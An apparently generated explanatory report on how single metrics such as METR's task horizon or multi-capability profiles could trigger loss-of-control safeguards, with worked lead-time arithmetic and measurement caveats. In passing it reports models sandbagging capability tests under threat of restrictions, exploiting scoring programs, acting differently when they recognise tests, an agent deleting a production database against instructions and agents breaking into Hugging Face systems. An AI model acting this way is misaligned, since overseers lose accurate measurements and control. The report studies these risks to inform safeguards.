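# Single metrics and capability profiles as triggers for loss-of-control safeguards

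## Loss of control, safeguards and the triggers that connect them

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for dangerous abilities, and several have promised extra protection once those abilities reach a certain level. Some of these promises concern loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and regaining it is hard or impossible. A safeguard is a measure that lowers this risk, such as restricted access, monitoring, stronger security or a halt to training. A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that links measurement results to safeguards. Its threshold is the value or level of capability at which it fires.

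Some triggers rest on a single headline number, such as the length of task that a model can complete. Others rest on a capability profile, which gives each capability a separate score and doesn't combine them into a total. Companies and regulators currently face a choice between the two. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable successors. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI's leaders proposed on the same day that safeguards should be ready before AI systems cross successive thresholds of intelligence. The 14-day wait is a small trigger, with a condition (the model advances the frontier) and a fixed consequence. The six-week delay, which Anthropic's chief executive,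 Dario Amodei, described as proactive, looks more like a one-off judgement.

### Degrees of loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe a case must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, applies the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models has a lower threshold, requiring only that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, the Code covers incidents that already happen. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, give the example of a coding agent that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing.

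*The Loss of Control Playbook* replaces the single line with three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. To define these degrees, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four prominent definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They separated deviation from bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a 2011 United States government risk assessment. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none were deviations, so Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control.

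The team acknowledges that the borders are rough, and twelve scenarios is a small sample. The method also has a weakness that matters for any attempt to measure danger. The scheme has two dimensions: severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Because the literature rarely gives enough detail on persistence, the team used the same dollar estimate for both. The chart therefore sorts scenarios by a single number and cannot distinguish a low-damage event that is nearly unstoppable from one that is easy to stop.

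Whether the events of 2026 count as loss of control depends on the definition. In July, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. A United Nations scientific panel treats loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that all three conditions for it were now present together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell went further in a November speech, saying that "significant loss of control events" were already under way (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss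 of control’*). On the Apollo scale, the same break-in is a deviation unless its cost approaches $1.4 billion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, still rated current capabilities as insufficient for a loss of control. These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Russell means failures that have happened and that people contained, while the Singapore document means failures with no clear way to regain control. The triggers discussed below are meant to prevent the bounded and strict degrees of loss of control, and deviations matter to them mainly as early evidence.

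### Capability and propensity

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls Bengio's three conditions capability, propensity and deployment environment. A capability is what a system can do when testers bring out its best performance. A propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. The deployment environment determines how much either one matters. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

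Most triggers rest on capability, partly because capability limits the harm that any propensity could cause and testers can search hard for that limit, an effort known as elicitation. Propensity is harder to measure before release because leading models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests and may act differently elsewhere. Capability tests have a related problem, since models in some experiments scored lower than usual after experimenters told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

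A capability trigger rests on the pessimistic assumption that a model able to undermine control might also be disposed to do so. It will sometimes impose safeguards on a capable model that would have behaved well. The alternative is to wait for evidence of bad intentions in systems that may be able to conceal them. The EU Code mixes capability and disposition in one list of sources of loss of control, which includes capabilities such as self-replication and behaviours such as power-seeking.

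### The if-then rule

Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment, set out the general form of a trigger in the Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. In his worked example, a developer whose model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction must make sure that no determined user can get that help and that terrorists cannot steal the model.

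Such a rule needs a measurement, and the most informative ones are the least practical. The ideal test for the weapons example would be to give novices the model and see whether they succeed, but nobody can run it. Developers can approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or fall back on written questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails these easier tests almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability, but one that passes may not have it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes that each threshold should come with a "limit eval", the hardest test that evaluators could in principle run. Once a model passes that test, evaluators have no practical way to rule out the capability, and the developer should act as if the model had it.

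Karnofsky uses "tripwire" for the dangerous capability itself, which triggers demanding safeguards when a model reaches it. The word is more useful in a narrower sense, for an early trigger that takes little effort to check and leads only to closer examination.

The last part of the rule is lead time, the interval between a trigger firing and the danger arriving, in which developers must build the safeguards. Some safeguards take years to prepare, such as security strong enough to keep a state's spies away from a model's files. There is no reliable method yet for detecting a model that seeks power against its developers' wishes. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the trigger fires when the dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present.

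The buffer needed depends on how fast scores rise and how long the safeguards take to build. Suppose danger begins at score d, the trigger fires at a lower score c, and the best models gain g points a year. The lead time is then (d − c)/g years. If scores rise by 15 points a year and the safeguards take eight months to build, the trigger must fire at least 10 points early. If scores rise twice as fast, a 10-point buffer leaves only four months.

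### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Capability is one of three quantities on which a threshold can be based. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes the three as follows.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A risk threshold is based on the likelihood and severity of harm. AI has no established risk threshold, but aviation does. Under United States guidance, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

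Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. The closer a measure is to risk, the more directly it captures what people care about, but the harder it is to estimate. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, whereas nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe with any confidence. Koessler and colleagues therefore use compute thresholds as a first filter and capability thresholds to trigger safeguards. They use risk thresholds indirectly, to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

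They also warn that a company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. They add that capability thresholds set without reference to risk may correspond to quite different levels of danger in different domains. For example, developers might set a strict threshold for persuasion and a lax one for autonomy. This second problem matters most for capability profiles, which need several thresholds at once.

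### Why one cut-off can fail

We can compare the two kinds of trigger exactly by writing a model's results as a list of capability scores, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), so that each model is a point in n-dimensional space. The models capable enough to cause a loss of control, if they had the propensity and the opportunity, make up some region D of that space.

A single-metric trigger uses a function f to reduce the list to one number and fires when f(x) ≥ c, where c is the cut-off. A profile trigger compares each capability's score with its own threshold tᵢ. An any-of rule fires when at least one score reaches its threshold, and an all-of rule fires only when every score does. A miss is a model inside D on which the trigger does not fire, and a false alarm is a model outside D on which it does.

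Suppose a model is scored from 0 to 100 on two capabilities, carrying out long tasks alone (x₁) and evading oversight (x₂), and is dangerous only if both scores are at least 60. The single metric is the average of the two scores, with a cut-off of 70.

| Model | x₁ | x₂ | Average | Dangerous? | Average ≥ 70 | All-of rule (60, 60) | Any-of rule (60, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 65 | 65 | yes | miss | fires | fires |
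| B | 100 | 45 | 72.5 | no | false alarm | does not fire | false alarm |
| C | 80 | 80 | 80 | yes | fires | fires | fires |

The average misses A, which is dangerous, and flags B, which works very well alone but cannot hide what it does. No other cut-off avoids both errors. A cut-off that catches every dangerous model must be 60 or lower, because a model at (60, 60) is already dangerous, but it would also flag a harmless model at (100, 20). Avoiding all false alarms would require a cut-off above 79.5, the average of a harmless model at (100, 59), and a dangerous model at (75, 75) would then be missed.

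The trigger makes mistakes because it uses the average of the two scores. A single metric sorts models perfectly when one of its contour lines (the sets of points with equal value) follows the border of D. The contour lines of an average are straight, but the border of D has a corner. A trigger that used the lower of the two scores, with a cut-off of 60, would have made no mistakes.

The example also favours the all-of rule because the rule's thresholds sit exactly on the edges of the dangerous region. If strength in one capability could make up for weakness in the other, so that danger began at a combined score of 120, an average with a cut-off of 60 would be exact and the all-of rule would miss a dangerous model at (90, 40). The same average would also work well if real models resembled A and C, with both scores rising together, because B would never occur. The choice therefore depends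 on the shape of the dangerous region and how far the profiles of real models depart from a common pattern.

### What researchers know about the dangerous region

Little is known about the first of these. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities and propensities a system needs to cause a loss of control, which sub-capabilities make them up, or the level at which any of them becomes critical. In the notation above, researchers agree on neither the axes nor the borders of D. The documents behind the two leading definitions both included deception, self-replication, AI research and situational awareness (a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances), but the list in the international report also included persuasion, offensive hacking and theory of mind. Researchers also disagree about whether a model must be able to copy itself to survive on its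 own in the world, and they have no agreed way to account for capabilities that are dangerous only in combination.

More recent work has not settled what combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats that experts disagree on this. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, covering models up to mid-2025, and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The rating for situational awareness ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible", depending on how strictly the reviewers scored. The review did not model how the properties combine.

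Stix and colleagues conclude that policymakers should for now work on where people deploy a model, what tools it has and what it has permission to do. This advice is sound and does not depend on knowing D, but it is limited because, as they point out, commercial and strategic pressure will push towards wider access as models become more useful. Karnofsky, faced with the same ignorance, argues instead that companies should commit to safeguards before there is consensus, since they are already building more capable systems without it. He treats provisional thresholds as educated guesses that developers revise as they learn. The two positions are compatible in practice, but Karnofsky's requires a way to tell good guesses from bad ones.

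### Five demands on a trigger

A good trigger has few misses. The threats that Karnofsky considers worth a commitment carry a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. After a strict loss of control, nobody could correct the rule.

It also has few false alarms. Safeguards delay useful products, and repeated warnings about harmless models lead people to ignore later warnings. The first two demands conflict wherever the metric fits the region badly, as the average does in the example.

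The third demand is enough lead time, which conflicts with the second. A lower cut-off gives more warning but fires on more models that are not yet dangerous. A tripwire eases this conflict somewhat, because a false alarm then leads only to an extra round of testing.

Fourth, a trigger must resist gaming. Developers who would bear the burden of safeguards have reason to prefer weak tests and favourable readings of the results. The experiments in which models scored lower under threat of restrictions suggest that models can also distort the results.

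Finally, the people who must act on a trigger, such as a board of directors or a regulator, need to understand what a result means and what follows from it, often at short notice. Early company policies used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave much room for argument when a decision has to be made. A single number is easier to understand, provided it stands for something a non-specialist can picture.

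## How task horizon is measured and why it makes an attractive trigger

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known number of this kind, the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

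### From human working time to a score

The calculation starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has complete instructions and a result that a program can score. David Rein, one of the researchers, gave examples in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. One of the easiest tasks is to pick, from a few file names, the file that probably holds a password, which takes a person a few seconds. A task of medium difficulty is to write a short script that processes a small data file. One of the hardest is to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model) have been scrambled, which takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

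METR pays skilled professionals to complete the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. These workers have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which keeps one slow worker from dominating the result. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

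Staff then connect the model to software that lets it use tools, and adjust this setup on a small set of practice tasks to get the model's best performance. They run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited the scoring program instead of solving the problem, and rescore them where necessary. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

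The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for each length of task:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and β are those that best match the model's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, the step from one hour to two counts as much as that from ten hours to twenty.

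For a model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.7, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task, 67% at two hours, 33% at eight hours and 20% at sixteen. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of quite different kinds. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

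### Human time and machine time

The hours in a task horizon measure how much work a task would be for a person. METR states on its tracker that they are not the length of time a model can work unattended, though people often read them that way. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go. At five times human speed, a model would finish a 16-hour task in a little over three hours.

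A regulator who mistook a two-month task horizon for two months of unattended operation might plan weekly inspections. But a model working at five times human speed would finish two months of human work (about 334 hours) in about 67 hours, less than three days, so it could start and finish between inspections.

A task also isn't long in METR's sense just because it takes a long time. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. The steps of a long task depend on each other, as when each repair to a complex program exposes a new fault. In a note for METR, one of the paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

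The horizon measures capability in a few technical fields, not danger directly. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not give the likelihood of an AI takeover. A trigger based on the horizon assumes that the dangerous region begins somewhere along that capability scale.

### Longer tasks for stronger models

The first suite, now called Time Horizon 1.0, had about 170 tasks, and few took people more than eight hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do, because the failures show where its ability ends. By early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

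In January 2026 METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The uncertainty shrank as a result. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

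This relief was brief. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

A newer suite, TH2, came out on 20 November 2026 with the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. It also reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker on work that called for judgement.

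*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a rough outside estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the task horizon of the strongest available models. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, derived it by converting Anthropic's internal capability index, so it carries the errors of both measures.

Estimates of the growth rate have changed along with the suites. The first paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong analysis published after the January update, put recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released 35 months later. That is 7.5 doublings, or one every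 4.7 months, which falls between the other two estimates.

### The case for the number

Defenders of task horizon first point out that its unit, human working time, is easy to understand. An index score of 150 means nothing to most people, but a minister or a company director knows roughly what a day's work by a good programmer involves. Rein told the AXRP interviewer that METR wanted a direct and intuitive link to real work, which is why it times people who would plausibly do such tasks in their jobs. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calls the approach the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, though she works at METR. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* recommends the chart to busy policymakers who can follow only one indicator.

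The second attraction is that one scale can cover models released over many years. An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually of similar difficulty. Early models fail nearly all of them and later ones pass nearly all of them, after which researchers can't use the benchmark to distinguish good models from better ones. They then compare scores on different tests and argue about how much harder the new test is. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts these tests on a common scale. GPT-2, from 2019, could manage the password question, and the same scale extends to models that do a day's work or more.

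METR also has a reason for measuring task length separately from expertise. Models had solved olympiad mathematics problems that few people can solve while still failing at everyday jobs with many steps, such as booking a flight. METR attributed this in 2025 to agents struggling more to string actions together than to perform any single one. Rein therefore wants the measure to exclude, as far as possible, how rare the necessary knowledge is, and to come closer to what he loosely calls agency. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that this assigns similar lengths to tasks of very different difficulty. Someone who knows calculus may solve a simple differential equation about as quickly as someone else multiplies two-digit numbers. Rein accepted that the question was open.

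This choice is reasonable for a loss-of-control trigger. To escape supervision, a model would have to carry out a plan with many dependent steps and recover from mistakes. METR's suite is also relevant because it covers software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, which feature in the routes to catastrophe that concern METR most. But a model could have this kind of persistence without being able to hide its actions, like model B in the earlier table.

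The strongest argument for task horizon as a trigger is that a steady trend can make it possible to foresee a threshold before it is reached. METR found that an exponential curve fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would climb towards infinity at a fixed date. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

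Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. An increase in task horizon from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller gain in capability than an increase from 100 hours to 200. This objection need not undermine forecasts of when the horizon will reach a given value, because they require only a steady trend in the measured number. But setting a buffer below a dangerous level requires a claim about how much danger each doubling adds, which is harder to defend.

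### Errors in level and errors in slope

Trend forecasts can tolerate surprisingly large errors in the horizon. Suppose the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every T months. After s months it is h₀ × 2^(s/T), so it reaches a chosen value H after

s = T × log₂(H/h₀) months.

If every measurement is too high by the same factor k, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. The forecast date is then too early by T × log₂ k months, where T is the doubling time in months. A twofold error makes the forecast one doubling time too early, which is 3.6 months on the fast trend and seven months on the slow one. A tenfold error makes it about 3.3 doubling times too early, or 12 months on the fast trend and 23 on the slow one.

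In the note for METR, the paper's author uses this reasoning to defend the early part of the chart. He regards the slope and the forecast drawn from it as the main results, and the slope hardly changes whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

Errors that grow with task length are more troublesome because they change the slope of the trend line. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR had the right lengths for short tasks but overestimated the longest by a factor of two, the error would add one more doubling and make the estimated doubling time 7% too short. But if the whole error fell within the most recent four doublings, an estimate based on those alone would be 20% too short. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author, has raised this concern. Most of the long tasks have estimated lengths, so METR could have misjudged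 how much progress sped up in 2025.

If the estimated growth rate is wrong, the forecast error grows the further ahead one looks. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra estimated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Less than two months later, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts much too conservative. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the same five hours would have grown to about 60 by December. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 was too wide for this one result to settle which trend was right. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast pace will fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets.

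Naam compares benchmark-based estimates of task horizon with OpenAI's records of its own research work and finds the estimates 33 times too long at 80% success. A constant gap of that size would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 18 months on the fast trend. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean the slope of the trend is also wrong.

### A halt at two months of human work

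*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. This rule would replace OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, which requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. The essay argues that OpenAI has not said how to measure either condition and that both would be met too late.

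The two-month figure comes from an estimate of how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. The essay calls the number somewhat arbitrary and possibly too permissive, but treats having a concrete commitment in advance as more important than the exact number.

METR counts a month as 167 working hours, so two months is 334 hours. Reaching that from a horizon of 16 hours takes log₂(334/16) = 4.4 doublings. The table shows how long this would take from 16 hours and from two other starting points.

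| Horizon at the start | Doublings to 334 hours | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |
| 16 hours | 4.4 | 16 months | 31 months |
| 32 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |

Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, when METR set that value as the limit of reliable measurement, models would reach the threshold around September 2027 on the fast trend and around the end of 2028 on the slow one. This 15-month gap is larger than the effect of doubling the starting value, which brings the date forward by one doubling time.

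The essay predicts roughly two years of preparation at a doubling time of about 3.5 months, longer than the table suggests. Two years would be about right from a 12-hour start if two months meant some 1,460 calendar hours, including nights and weekends. Counting calendar hours rather than working hours adds 2.1 doublings, or almost eight months on the fast trend, so a rule of this kind must specify which hours count towards a month.

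Forecasters can tolerate an error in the level of the task horizon because it only shifts their predicted dates, but when the horizon triggers a safeguard, the same error determines whether the safeguard arrives on time. If METR's figure is half the true one, the halt comes one doubling time late. The error doesn't cancel out, because the threshold comes from real research while the measurement comes from self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR's author warns that most month-long human projects involve collaboration, and that the suite he was describing had no tasks with repeated exchanges between model and person. A model could therefore reach a measured horizon of 334 hours and still be unable to produce the conference paper on which that threshold is based, or it could produce one well before reaching 334 hours.

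Halting a training run needs little buffer because a developer can do it almost at once. The safeguards in the earlier example take eight months to prepare, so they need a buffer of 2.2 doublings on the fast trend. If danger began at a task horizon of 334 hours, their trigger would have to fire at about 72 hours on the fast trend but could wait until about 151 hours on the slow one.

Enforcing the halt would require tasks much longer than those in the May 2026 suite, including some longer than 334 hours that the best models fail. Timing three people on a single task of that length would take about 1,000 hours of skilled work, even if all three succeeded. The independent body would also need access to models before release. METR's tracker covers only public models, and METR cautions against treating it as a complete record of the most capable ones. In May 2026, the tracker had no horizon for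 GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

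## How far the horizon figure depends on tasks, success rate and human baselines

A halt at a fixed horizon makes sense only if other competent testers would get roughly the same figure as METR. METR's staff found that reasonable changes to the data and analysis can lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to as little as five, so those choices could have determined whether the model reached a trigger set at eight or ten hours.

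### The choice of tasks

METR's 228 tasks take humans anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. With so few tasks spread over that range, those of a given length may happen to be mostly of one type, and a model that is good at that type will look better than it is. METR estimates the size of this effect by resampling. It repeatedly draws a new suite at random from the existing one (first families of similar tasks, then tasks, then individual attempts) and fits the curve again each time. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

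The interval often runs from half the central estimate to double it, and is wider for models near the limit of the suite. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the first suite, it ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes around an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. In his note for METR defending the trend, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A trigger therefore has to specify which part of the interval counts. With a threshold of 10 hours, Opus 4.5 would have triggered a rule based on the upper end of the interval but not one based on the central estimate.

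In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tried eleven other ways of drawing a curve through the same results. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which generally left them inside METR's intervals. Barry concludes that the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

Barry also recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks that METR has made public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems.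 Opus 4.6 would therefore set off a 10-hour trigger only if the suite included these few tasks. Skill at AI research matters to loss of control, which is a reason to keep them, but the rule's designers should decide before they see the results.

### Other kinds of work

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and his colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to nine existing benchmarks, estimating human times where nobody had measured them. Horizons for software, scientific questions and competition mathematics were roughly 50 to 200 minutes in early 2025. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The self-driving horizon, measured in a different way, took about 20 months to double.

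The horizon measure fails altogether for some kinds of work. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so no length of video marks the limit of its ability. The price of a freelance programming job, which should reflect the hours involved, didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the human baseline, the type of task and the available attempts.

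A trigger must therefore specify its domain, and a short horizon in one domain is weak reassurance about another. OSWorld, a paper introducing a test of desktop computer use, attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. A model that clicks inaccurately could still do a great deal of damage through text commands.

None of the nine benchmarks tested a dangerous capability directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute tracks cybersecurity tasks separately, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported progress ahead of the earlier trend. METR's suite mixes cybersecurity tasks with ordinary programming, so a single horizon figure could fail to show that a model had become dangerous in cybersecurity first.

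### Benchmark tasks and laboratory work

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR scored the tasks in its first paper for "messiness", using 16 features that make real work hard. The critic Nathan Witkin points out in Transformer that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result. METR acknowledges on its tracker that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when reviewers judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on a scoring program.

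Figures from inside AI companies give some idea of the size of the gap. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

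In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates a 33-fold gap between the length of task that models can complete according to benchmarks and the length they complete in OpenAI's own work. He puts the OpenAI figure at 16 minutes at 80% success, after raising it to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. For Google, he estimates about nine minutes, a 41-fold gap. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the rest reflects the messiness of real work.

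Whether the gap is widening, as Naam argues, may depend on the success rate. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with the two groups of tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The March figures give about 50 minutes, so the 50% horizon doubled every five months, which is close to METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. A curve fitted to two points is rough, and researchers may have changed the kinds of task they give to agents. But on this reading, agents improved quickly at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones, so Naam's criticism would weaken an 80% trend more than a 50% one.

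### A flat stretch in the scale

Even within METR's suite, a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They dropped METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Instead, they estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which models solved it, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

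Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours. The new curves predicted results on unseen task families better than the standard curve on all 12 measures, although much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new and standard curves nearly coincide.

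This flat stretch is far below any threshold now under discussion, but there could be another at longer task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty were flat between 16 and 160 hours, one modest improvement could take a model from below a 40-hour threshold to well above 100 hours, and a buffer of two doublings would give almost no lead time.

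The reanalysis also raises doubts about what the horizon measures. Its statistical model gives each AI system an ability score before converting anything into hours. After simple rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the reanalysis's own horizons do. METR's figure may therefore measure general skill at these tasks, expressed in hours.

### Which success rate to use

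METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success, and both come from the same fitted curve. If d is the number of doublings between a task's length and the 50% horizon, the curve gives a success rate of 80% when e^(−βd) = 1/4. So βd = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, and

h₈₀ = h₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/β).

On the first suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, or 3.42 doublings, which implies a slope β of about 0.41. If the slope had been about 0.6, the average METR reports for the first suite, the same 50% horizon would have meant an 80% horizon of 58 minutes.

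The 80% figure depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve, which METR cannot estimate well for a single model. When Barry tested the curves on unseen tasks, the version that gave every model the same slope predicted best. In that version the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information.

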